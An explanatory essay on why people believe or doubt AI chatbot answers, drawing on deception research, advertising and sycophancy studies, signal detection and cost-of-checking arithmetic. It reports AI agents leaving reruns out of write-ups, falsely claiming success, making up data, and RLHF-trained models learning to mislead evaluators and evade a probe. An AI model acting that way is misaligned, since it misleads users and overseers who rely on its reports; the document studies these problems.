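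Expertise helps only if a claim conflicts with something the expert knows, and an invented source can support a good point. This may be why the fictitious case *R v J* went undetected for so long. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the child's barrister accepted that several of the legal principles attributed to the case were uncontroversial. A prosecutor would have found nothing to object to in those principles, and might not have recognized the case name as false because no lawyer knows the name of every case.

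People without such knowledge are in a worse position, and they are often the ones who turn to a chatbot. Hicks notes that most cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves in court, often because they could not get a lawyer. Their lack of legal training may explain this, but they may also use chatbots more than lawyers do or have less access to legal databases.

The problem can also arise when AI replaces the person who would have noticed a mistake. Willison quotes a humorous TikTok video by Ada James about Brenda, an office worker who writes the spreadsheet formulas for a financial report. Her boss used to send the report back to her when it needed a change. Now he asks an AI system instead, and he can't recognise its mistakes because he doesn't understand Excel.

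People who don't know a subject can still look things up if they have a reliable record to consult, but this is becoming less simple. If the *Guardian* is right about the source of *R v J*, the prosecutor found it through an internet search, which many people would use to check a chatbot. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering can also invent material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put their error rate at between 17% and 33%, though newer tools may do better. The library also discusses how legal databases represent invented cases. When a judge adopts a fake citation, as in the dispute over the dog, it becomes part of a genuine court order, where the next person who searches for it may find it.

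## Do people suspect an AI system of having a motive to mislead?

A motive to mislead is the remaining trigger on Levine's list, but people seldom seem to suspect a chatbot of having one until somebody tells them about it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that, for some of them, included advertisements in its answers. Participants struggled to spot the ads, but those who knew about them found the practice manipulative and the answers less trustworthy.

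### How a motive causes doubt

In 2010, Levine, Rachel Kim and J. Pete Blair set out the *projected motive model*, which holds that people doubt a speaker more when they can see what he would gain by lying. Confessions and denials are a good test of the model because people usually have nothing to gain by falsely confessing to wrongdoing, while a guilty person has an obvious reason to deny it. In three experiments, people almost always believed confessions and often doubted denials. People who judge this way will correctly believe true confessions, but they will also believe false ones and doubt some honest denials.

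Believing confessions is sensible if few of them are false. Levine later reexamined data on 485 people from several versions of an experiment on cheating. Interviewers had used different methods, including accusations and false claims to have evidence. Confessions were frequent, and few of them were false. Other researchers' experiments on false confessions conflict with this result, and Levine suggests that his theory may not fully apply to confessions.

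A confession differs from a denial in more than motive, so it helps to vary the motive alone. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues, 2020) came close to this. Its 300 participants, nearly all students, read a statement by a fictional Ms. K., who accused a coworker of trying to sexually assault her. Some first learned that the coworker had recently won a promotion instead of her and that the two had argued. Others learned that she had won the promotion and that the two got on well. The rest had no such information.

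The statement came in three versions. The fullest version had many features that are more common in true accounts, such as unusual details and admitted gaps in memory. The researchers removed some of these features to make the other two. The table shows how many participants in each group judged the statement true.

| | Fullest version | Medium version | Sparsest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect a motive | 88% | 59% | 52% |
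| Reason to think there was no motive | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| No information | 82% | 88% | 84% |

Participants with no information about a motive rated the content of the sparsest version as poorer than that of the fullest, but believed it about as often. Participants who suspected a motive treated the poorer content as a reason for doubt. Evidence that Ms. K. had no motive made no reliable difference, which fits Levine's theory, since people who already presume honesty don't need reassurance.

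The experiment did not isolate motive completely. Participants in the motive group also read that the coworker denied everything and claimed never to have visited Ms. K.'s office after work, so his denial may have caused some of the doubt. Each percentage is also based on only 31 to 35 people.

People who judge statements for a living respond to motives too. *Professionals experienced with Statement Validity Assessment focus on statement characteristics* (2026) put a similar case to 325 German specialists in assessing witness statements. On a scale from 0 to 1, information about a motive had an effect size of 0.05 on whether they believed the statement, compared with 0.08 among Schemmel's students. The quality of the statement had an effect size of 0.33, compared with 0.05 among the students. The study suggests that the specialists differed from the students mainly in how much weight they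 gave to content.

*Judgments of honest and deceptive communication in art forgery controversies* (Lee, Park and Levine, 2021) examines how people judged two Korean artists in real controversies over whether their work had been forged. In both cases, the results were consistent with people judging honesty partly by apparent motive. Cause and effect are harder to establish in a real controversy than in a laboratory, because someone who has decided that an artist is lying may then look for a motive.

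### Whose motive?

A roofer who recommends a new roof stands to profit from the advice. When a chatbot gives the advice, someone else may profit. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot on the roofer's website whether she needs a new roof, and the chatbot runs on a language model from a large AI company. She could suspect the AI company, the roofer or the model of having a motive to mislead her.

The AI company wants customers to keep using its products, and it may sell advertising. The homeowner can find out roughly how the company makes its money, but she cannot tell from an answer whether this affected what the model wrote. A company's interest in slanting answers is also poor evidence that it does so. Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that puts personalised advertising inside its answers, and they write that AI companies' own ventures inspired it. Their chatbot shows that such advertising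 is technically possible, but not how often commercial interests shape the answers people ordinarily get.

The roofer's interest is easier for the homeowner to see, as long as she remembers that the chatbot is his. A business can give the chatbot on its website instructions that visitors never see, and Shaw and Nave's experiments leave little doubt that such instructions work. The homeowner can, however, ask the same question of a system the roofer does not control.

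She might also worry that the model is telling her what she wants to hear. Researchers call a system's tendency to flatter and agree with its user *sycophancy*. Training on people's preferences can produce it unintentionally. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The homeowner can test for sycophancy by asking in two separate conversations, saying in one that she thinks the roof is fine and in the other that she thinks it needs replacing. But she may not think to, because people usually look for motives when a source seems to want something from them, and an agreeable answer doesn't give that impression.

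Finally, the model might mislead her to pursue a goal of its own. She has almost no way to tell this from a conversation. The best evidence comes from records of AI agents at work, such as the two in Epoch AI's test, which left most or all of their reruns out of their write-ups. They may have done this to appear successful, or they may have been reproducing a bad habit common in the scientific papers they learned from. A user has more reason to consider such goals when an agent reports on its own work than when a chatbot answers a question about roofs, because the agent's work may be accepted or rejected based on its report.

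### Hidden advertising

People readily think of commercial motives when asked. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 56.3% expected advertisements to appear in chatbots' answers within a year and 12.5% did not. More than a third of the comments about possible harms concerned trust and objectivity, and about a fifth concerned false claims about the advertised product. One respondent predicted that because people trust AI, they would "often fail to notice" hidden advertisements.

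Tang and colleagues had already found something similar when they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads chosen to suit the user, or labelled ads of the same kind. Participants missed many of the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly, possibly because an answer that names a particular product seems more helpful than general advice.

The survey and the experiment are compatible. A survey question about advertising makes people think about who profits, but people discussing running shoes with a chatbot may not think about the AI company's income. Advertisements on web pages usually have a border, a logo or a different typeface, which people have had years to learn to recognize. A recommendation in a chatbot's paragraph looks like the sentences around it.

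Tang's chatbot dates from 2024. People who have since become used to seeing ads alongside AI answers may recognise them more easily, or may assume that anything unlabelled is not an ad.

### What disclosure changes

If people don't notice a motive, a company could disclose it. The effect of disclosure depends on whether researchers measure what people think of the system or whether people do what it suggests. In Tang's experiment, disclosure made people think worse of the answers, but people can still buy a product when they resent the advertising for it.

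*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people received advice from a sycophantic AI system. The researchers assigned them to see either no label or one of three. The first label said they were dealing with AI, the second said the system was sycophantic, and the third said it was sycophantic and explained what this could do to them. The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both sycophancy labels made people see the system as slightly less objective, trust it a little less and feel less inclined to use it again.

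The largest of these effects was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust among people who saw the shorter sycophancy label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the system more than the average person who saw that label. The researchers had decided beforehand that they were interested in effects of at least 0.15, and most of the differences they found were smaller. The labels had little effect on how far people followed the advice, and they did not stop people from feeling that the system understood and cared about them.

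*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people talked with a persuasive chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a label identifying it as AI, and some saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. This was not because the chatbot behaved differently, since its software received no information about which label a person had seen.

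People in this experiment learned almost nothing new from the AI label. When asked at the end whom they had been talking to, 98% of those who saw no label correctly chose an AI chatbot. Many transparency laws and company policies concern whether people know they are talking to an AI, but people can know this without knowing what the chatbot is for.

About 79% of the people who were shown the disclosure of intent remembered it afterwards, compared with 98% for the AI label. If the disclosure affected only people who noticed it, and everyone who noticed it remembered it, its effect on them would be about a quarter larger than the average effect on everyone shown it. But people's memories of labels are unreliable. Of the participants who were shown no label, 29.5% reported seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI.

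It is unclear why disclosing an intent to persuade reduced persuasion, while warning about sycophancy hardly changed how people responded to advice. People may want to resist persuasion but may already be inclined to follow agreeable advice. A sycophancy warning also describes a general tendency, so users have to work out which parts of an answer it has affected. Because the experiments also differed in their tasks and wording, answering the question would require testing both kinds of warning in a single experiment.

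### Do people think machines are neutral?

Some researchers suggest that people might also not suspect a chatbot because they think machines are more objective than people. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, calls this rule of thumb the *machine heuristic*. A person who applies it assumes that a machine follows fixed rules and has no feelings or interests that could bias it. If she believes this about chatbots, she won't suspect one of having a motive to mislead her.

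A user in the truth-default has not thought about motives at all, so a mention of advertising might be enough to make her wonder whether the chatbot has one. But a user who relies on the machine heuristic could consider whether the chatbot has a motive to mislead her and conclude that it has no interests. To become suspicious, she would need a reason to think that somebody else's interests had shaped its answers.

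The heuristic does not always favour machines. In a German online experiment in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information about sunscreen containing nanoparticles and were told it came from either a chatbot or a human scientist. The researchers expected the chatbot to seem more objective, but participants rated the scientist as more objective. They also rated the scientist as more trustworthy, at 5.64 out of 7 compared with 5.11 for the chatbot. Sundar and Maria Molina have also described a *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines lack the flexibility that human judgment requires, which may have lowered the chatbot's ratings.

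The trustworthiness score in that experiment combined three qualities that psychologists distinguish in a human expert: expertise (knowing the subject), integrity (being honest and keeping to proper standards) and goodwill (having the listener's interests at heart). People might doubt a source's integrity or goodwill because they suspect a motive, but they can doubt its expertise without suspecting one. The chatbot's lower score could therefore mean only that people thought it knew less.

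Even ratings of objectivity may not measure beliefs about motive alone. People who thought a source was objective also tended very strongly to think it was trustworthy, so the questions may all have measured one general impression. People also rated the same information as more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once, although the speed at which text appears is not evidence of whose interests it serves.

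A scientist giving free advice about sunscreen has no obvious reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment could not show whether people suspect a machine less than a person who does have a reason. To find out, researchers could give people the same recommendation from a salesman and from a chatbot on the salesman's website, and tell some of them that the salesman earns a commission. If the machine heuristic removes the trigger for suspicion, learning about the commission should cause less doubt about the chatbot's recommendation than about the salesman's.

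In the experiment on persuasive chatbots, nearly everyone knew that they were talking to a machine, but the chatbot was still less persuasive when people were told its purpose. This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that believing machines are neutral makes people ignore a motive. The belief may make them slower to think of one.

### Can an AI system have a motive?

People can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot has motives or only serves the motives of others. One argument that it can have motives relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system if this helps predict what it will do. Suppose a programming agent invents test results only when they will get its work accepted. Someone could predict when it will do this by assuming that it wants acceptance, but not by looking only for carelessness.

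The opposing argument is that a motive has to matter to whoever has it. A roofer who lies about a roof wants the money and fears for his reputation. A language model does not need money, and it may behave the same way after a user catches it in a falsehood. On this view, its apparent wish to please is a pattern left by training, and the only motives involved belong to the people who built, trained or deployed the model.

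Part of this disagreement is only about what "motive" means, but part of it can be tested. If the agent makes false reports just as often when it gains nothing from them, there is little reason to attribute a motive to mislead to it, even on Dennett's view.

People become suspicious when they think a source has a motive to mislead, whether or not it does. They doubted Ms. K., a fictional character who had neither lied nor told the truth, after learning about a grudge. Tang's chatbot did promote products, but people who missed the ads did not have that reason to suspect it.

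Attributing a motive to an AI system is useful if it helps a listener predict which statements are false, and she can do this without deciding whether the system has a mind. The roofer's interest is a reason to check what his chatbot says about replacing a roof, but not what it says about when slate came into fashion. Sycophancy is a reason to check answers to questions that reveal what the user hopes to hear. Neither would help her find an invented reference that serves nobody's interests.

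## Does suspicion make people more accurate, or only more doubtful?

Suspicion often makes people reject more true claims as well as more false ones, which can leave their overall accuracy about the same. It makes them more accurate when it leads them to evidence that separates true claims from false ones, such as a record they can look up.

### Better judgment or more doubt

Suppose an editor at a medical publisher reads claims written by an AI system and flags the ones she thinks are false. If she starts catching more false claims, she may have become better at recognising them, or she may just be flagging more claims, true or false. Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell true claims from false ones, from the *criterion*, which is how readily they say "false". A trigger for suspicion may change either.

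The theory's vocabulary comes from radar, as the Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* explains. Here, a *hit* is a false claim that the editor flags, a *miss* is a false claim that she lets through, and a *false alarm* is a true claim that she flags. Sensitivity, written *d′*, compares two rates, using a formula that Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, apply to news:

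*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If the editor judges claims only by how they sound, and flags 35% of the false ones and 25% of the true ones, her *d′* is −0.385 + 0.674, or about 0.29. Someone who flagged both kinds equally often would score 0.

Suppose a warning makes the editor readier to say "false" but no better at telling true claims from false ones. If she now flags 45% of the false claims and her *d′* stays at 0.29, she also flags about 34% of the true ones. For every hundred claims of each kind, she catches ten more false ones than before but wrongly flags nine more true ones.

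### Why the mix of claims matters

Whether the editor's new habit is an improvement depends on how many of the claims are true. Hee Sun Park and Levine's probability model, which Levine describes in his research summary, predicts overall accuracy from the mix:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Before the warning, the editor was right about 75% of the true claims and 35% of the false ones. If half the claims are true, her overall accuracy is (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.35 × 0.5), or 55%. If 95% are true, her accuracy is 73%, although her skill hasn't changed. The table compares her with someone who believes everything.

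| Share of claims that are true | Editor before the warning | Editor after the warning | Someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| 95% | 73% | 65% | 95% |

The warning helps when most claims are false and hurts when most are true. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, it would seem to make almost no difference.

Three experiments with 568 participants in all support the Park-Levine probability model. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues found that accuracy rose in a straight line with the proportion of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. The *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015) objected to how they had compared the model with interpersonal deception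 theory, a rival in which liars and listeners adjust to each other as they talk.

The formula is arithmetic, but it gives a straight line only if people's accuracy on truths and on lies stays the same as the mix changes. That may not hold for someone who uses an AI system for months and learns how often it is wrong, just as Nadarevic and Bell's participants learned how often advertisements were false.

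Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Given 2,000 claims, 95% of them true, the editor before the warning would wrongly flag 475 true claims and miss 65 of the 100 false ones. Someone who believed everything would flag none and miss all 100. The believer is more accurate, at 95% against 73%, but if the claims are drug doses, a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary phone call and a miss might lead to a death. The editor catches 35 false claims that the believer misses but raises 475 false alarms, so she does less harm overall if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison requires her two error rates, not just her overall accuracy.

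### Experiments that made people suspicious

Early research suggested that people might be most accurate when moderately suspicious. In *When lovers become leery*, McCornack and Levine (1990) tested how well people in 107 unmarried couples could detect a partner's deception. They expected moderate suspicion to improve accuracy substantially, and under certain conditions it did. People's general tendency to be suspicious of others also affected their accuracy.

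Levine later changed his mind about what suspicion had done. In 1999, he, Park and McCornack described the *veracity effect*, in which people judge truths more accurately than lies because they lean towards belief. Suspicion might therefore have opposite effects on accuracy for truths and for lies. In 2011, Rachel Kim and Levine tested this idea against the older one. They induced one of three levels of suspicion in each of 91 people and showed them recorded interviews in which people denied cheating. The results fitted the newer idea better. According to Levine's 2021 commentary, suspicion lowered accuracy on truths and raised it on lies, and the two changes averaged out.

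A change of criterion would produce that pattern. In ordinary conversation, the gains on lies and losses on truths would not cancel out, because most statements are honest and the losses would be larger. Levine therefore thinks that suspicion is useful where deception is "pervasive or pernicious", and that the hard part is being suspicious in the right situations.

Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, reported a more surprising result. They asked students to watch videos of liars and truth-tellers while either squinting, which people associate with distrust, or opening their eyes wide, which they associate with trust. The students thought the researchers were studying the effect of an extra task. In the first experiment, 93 students each watched eight people deny stealing $100, though some had stolen it. In the second, 54 students each watched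 one silent clip, and some received no instruction about their eyes. The table shows how deceitful the students thought the speakers were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Liars | Truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, squinting | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| Experiment 1, wide eyes | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Experiment 2, squinting | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| Experiment 2, wide eyes | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| Experiment 2, no instruction | 3.86 | 3.63 |

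Students who squinted judged the truth-tellers more deceitful than the liars. A stricter criterion for honesty would have raised the deceit ratings of both groups, so it cannot explain this. In the first experiment, squinting did not make students more doubtful on average, since those who squinted rated the liars as more honest than the wide-eyed students did.

Stel and colleagues suggest that distrust makes people think more deliberately, and so rely more on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave. In the second experiment, squinting students who had watched a truth-teller mentioned an average of 1.75 unreliable signs, such as averted eyes or smiling, while those who had watched a liar mentioned 0.75. These signs accounted for part of the effect.

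In a 2021 commentary on this paper, Levine agreed that distrust makes people worse at recognising honesty, but he doubted the explanation. Smiling and averted eyes are roughly as common among truth-tellers as among liars, so people who rely on them should do about as well as if they were guessing. To be wrong as consistently as the squinting students, they would need a sign that strongly indicated the opposite of what they thought it did. In hundreds of earlier results, people scored slightly above chance, and Levine suspected that the speakers in the videos were unusual.

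In their reply, *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) argued that Levine had compared their results with studies of a different state of mind. A suspicious person is uncertain about someone's motives, whereas a distrustful person expects the worst. They also argued that hand movements do mislead people, because many expect liars to move their hands more, but liars tend to move them less. They had claimed only that mistaken beliefs explained part of the effect.

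Neither side explains such a large reversal convincingly. Only 15 students in the second experiment (27.8%) mentioned hand movements. Unusual speakers don't fully explain it either, because all the groups saw speakers from the same set of videos. The second experiment had six groups of about nine people, so chance may have played a large part. It is also uncertain how distrustful the students were. In a pilot with 24 people, squinting lowered trust in faces in photographs, but the first experiment's measure of trust in the speakers was too unreliable to use, and the second experiment had none.

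The distinction between suspicion and distrust is useful even if the result does not hold up. Stel and colleagues note that suspicious people are more willing to look for information, while distrustful people feel they already know what to expect. But the students in these experiments had no way to look for more information. They could only watch a face, and in the second experiment they could not hear what was said.

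### Doubts that spread to true news

Efforts to make the public more suspicious of misinformation can also make people doubt true claims, as the editor's warning did. In 2022, survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, many of these made people more doubtful of both false and true claims. In Hong Kong, they had no reliable effects.

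Fact-checks that named the politician responsible lowered Americans' ratings of false claims by about 0.35 on a four-point scale, and their ratings of true claims by about 0.11. But people see far more true news than false. If a point of misplaced doubt is as harmful as a point of misplaced belief, the fact-checks do more harm than good once true claims outnumber false ones by more than about three to one. The effects on Americans had disappeared a week later, however, so both the harm and the benefit may be brief.

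People judging news may also be too doubtful to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but made slightly larger errors about true news. This reverses the truth-bias Levine finds when people judge one another. Many people distrust journalists, and most of the experiments asked directly about accuracy, so participants were not in the truth-default state.

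False news also tends to be more sensational and surprising than true news, which gives readers a clue that it is false. A chatbot's invented court case has no such features, so people's skill at spotting false headlines is weak evidence of how well they would spot an invented case.

Researchers disagree about whether training can make people better at telling reliable information from unreliable information without making them more doubtful in general. Much of the debate concerns *inoculation*, or *prebunking*, which teaches people about the manipulative techniques used in misinformation before they encounter it. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They concluded that inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable news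 from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media-literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true news from false, and only made them more willing to call news false. The two analyses cover different sets of interventions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both used signal detection theory, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the main reason.

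In the second analysis, paying people for correct answers improved their sensitivity but didn't change their criterion, and feedback changed neither. If these results for news also apply to chatbots, the participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, who received both pay and feedback, probably benefited more from the pay.

### The same problem with AI advice

People who override AI advice often reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants overrode the system's advice in 30.5% of all trials. About two-thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. Participants followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice in 63.9% of trials. If they had always followed the advice, the figure would have been 75%.

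Changing the interface mainly changed how often people accepted the advice. With one version, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The gap between the two rates was 11.6 percentage points with the first version and 12.8 with the second, so people were not much better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

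*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in ten datasets, which included skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements, while people's final answers were right in only about half, so they would have done better by always switching.

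Berger's participants doubted the AI too much and tended to keep the judgment they had already formed. Shaw and Nave's participants doubted it too little, and many may have consulted the chatbot because they were stuck. A warning that made both groups more suspicious could help Shaw and Nave's participants but harm Berger's.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people using AI systems and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking. A fall in reliance on wrong answers could therefore mean that people checked more, or only that they had become more reluctant to accept any answer.

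Several of the experiments in the review suggest that doubt and better judgment do not go together reliably:

- Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people logic and estimation problems, and tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in some cases, but they generally did not help people rely on the right advice.
- Spearing and colleagues (2025) lowered people's trust in AI as a source of information, but specific pieces of AI misinformation influenced them as much as before.
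- Kıyak and colleagues (2026) showed medical students the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses.

Similarly, the contradictions in Chen and colleagues' experiment made participants more doubtful but no more accurate.

Telling people where a system tends to fail had more promising results. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), which Blanchard and colleagues also review, descriptions of an AI system's typical mistakes helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. With such a description, people can become more suspicious of the answers likely to be wrong without becoming more suspicious of the rest.

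### Evidence or a closer look

Concentrating harder on the signs of lying will not help much if those signs barely differ between true and false messages. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, concluded that people are poor at detecting lies mainly because behaviour reveals so little, even though their intuitions about which behaviour to notice are better than their stated beliefs. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, recommends "seeking a better signal", mainly by checking facts and thinking critically about what someone has said.

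Better information can make people much more accurate. It did in *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), an experiment cited by Street in which people knew each speaker's incentive to lie. But the researchers had designed that incentive to predict lying, and a motive is seldom so informative in ordinary life.

Asking questions can also produce better information, but only if they are the right ones. In *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans. Their accuracy was about 30% with some types of question and reached 65% with others. Simply hearing someone being questioned makes people believe that person more without making them more accurate, which Levine calls the *probing effect*. Something similar may have happened to the participants in Kim and colleagues' study who became more confident after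 questioning ChatGPT again.

Outside evidence can greatly improve the editor's accuracy on the 2,000 claims. Before the warning, she flagged 475 true claims and 35 false ones. If she looks up all 510 in a reliable drug reference instead of rejecting them, she can clear the true claims and correct the false ones. Her accuracy then rises from 73% to about 97%, which is higher than if she believed everything.

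Looking claims up also changes the effect of the warning. When the editor rejected whatever she doubted, the warning lowered her accuracy from 73% to 65%. If she looks up what she doubts instead, the warning leads her to do about 180 more searches and catch ten more errors, which raises her accuracy slightly. She still misses 55 false claims because they never seemed wrong to her, so she has no reason to look them up.

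## What follows when a false answer looks just like a true one?

If false answers look just like true ones, a reviewer cannot find them by reading more carefully. She can still decide which answers to check against outside evidence, based on how often the system is wrong, how much harm an error would do and how long a check takes. She can also check some answers at random.

### Why closer reading stops helping

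The editor at the medical publisher still missed most of the false claims because they seemed fine to her. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much her impression of a claim was worth:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds that a claim is false before the reader reads it. With 5 false claims for every 95 true ones, they are 5 to 95. The *likelihood ratio* is how common a feature is among false claims, divided by how common it is among true ones. The *posterior odds* are the odds that a claim with that feature is false.

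Before the warning, the editor doubted 35% of false claims and 25% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Since 5% of all claims were false, her doubt raised the odds that a claim was false from 5:95 to 7:95, so about 7% of the claims she doubted were false.

If true and false claims seem wrong to her equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, so her doubt doesn't change the odds that a claim is false. Of the claims she doubts, 5% are false, the same share as among the claims she believes. Rereading the claims would not help, because nothing she could notice is more common in the false ones.

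This holds only if the ratio is 1 for the text as a whole, not just for each feature separately. Two sentences might each be as common in true answers as in false ones but contradict each other. The ratio also depends on the reader, since a pharmacist who remembers the correct dose will notice a wrong one.

### Clues that reviewers cannot use

Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell true answers from false ones, either because the text contains no clue or because she misses it. More time, training or better software may help her find a clue she missed, but if the text contains none, she needs evidence from elsewhere.

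*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate language models' answers, reports that evaluators had difficulty spotting logical contradictions. Fluent, well-organised answers made them more likely to fill gaps and resolve contradictions themselves, and they often skimmed for keywords. More careful readers might have caught some of these errors. But careful reading could not have shown the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments the models' internal probabilities, which were informative but hidden.

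When a model admits that it has failed, almost any reader can take that as a clue that its answer is wrong. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that software for detecting such admissions found them in only 1.5% of 4,010 correct answers. If 30% of a model's wrong answers contained one, an admission would be about 20 times as likely in a wrong answer as in a correct one. But models' tendency to disclose failure was unstable under reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. In some wrong answers the model falsely claimed success, and others ended without comment. A reviewer who has learned to rely on admissions could therefore lose her best clue when the developer retrains the model.

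### How training can remove the clues

When developers train a model on human approval, they can unintentionally remove clues that an answer is false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared models before and after this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

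They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward. One reward imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how evaluators did with each model.

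| | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers they approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In one version of the reading task, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators worked at least as hard after training as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

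Training removed many of the clues that evaluators had relied on. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model made fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first, and its code became harder to read, so they depended more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

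Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, software that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. The model's internal activity may still have contained a clue, but neither the evaluators nor this probe could use it.

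The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors harder to see, but its percentages do not describe current systems. The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had little time. Even after the models were trained, evaluators rejected about half of the wrong programs, so those programs did not look exactly like correct ones. The effect also depends on what developers reward, because when the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

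Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI found its models hiding mistakes and making up data, so the problem did not end with the models of 2024. But these are only the cases that OpenAI detected, so they do not show how often a reviewer would have missed something similar.

Reviewers who know the subject can still notice some errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a likelihood ratio of 4.4. If 5% of the ratings had been wrong, an expert's disagreement would have raised the probability of an error from 5% to about 19%. However, the experts also rated the videos themselves, so they weren't relying only on the system's output. They caught 55%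 of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

### When a check is worth its cost

A reviewer with no clues can still work out whether a check is worthwhile. On average, it is if:

probability that the answer is false × harm if nobody catches it × chance that the check finds the error > cost of the check

Suppose a company uses an AI system to summarise supplier contracts. An error that nobody catches takes staff 20 hours to sort out later. A reviewer can compare a summary with the contract in 10 minutes and finds 90% of errors by doing so.

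If 2% of the summaries are false, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 1,200 × 0.9, or 21.6 minutes. A check takes only 10 minutes, so the company should check every summary. If only 0.5% are false, a check saves an average of 5.4 minutes, and checking every summary wastes time. A check saves as much time as it takes when about 0.93% of the summaries are false.

This rule applies even when no summary seems suspicious. Before anyone reads the summaries, a manager who knows the rate can decide that they all need checking.

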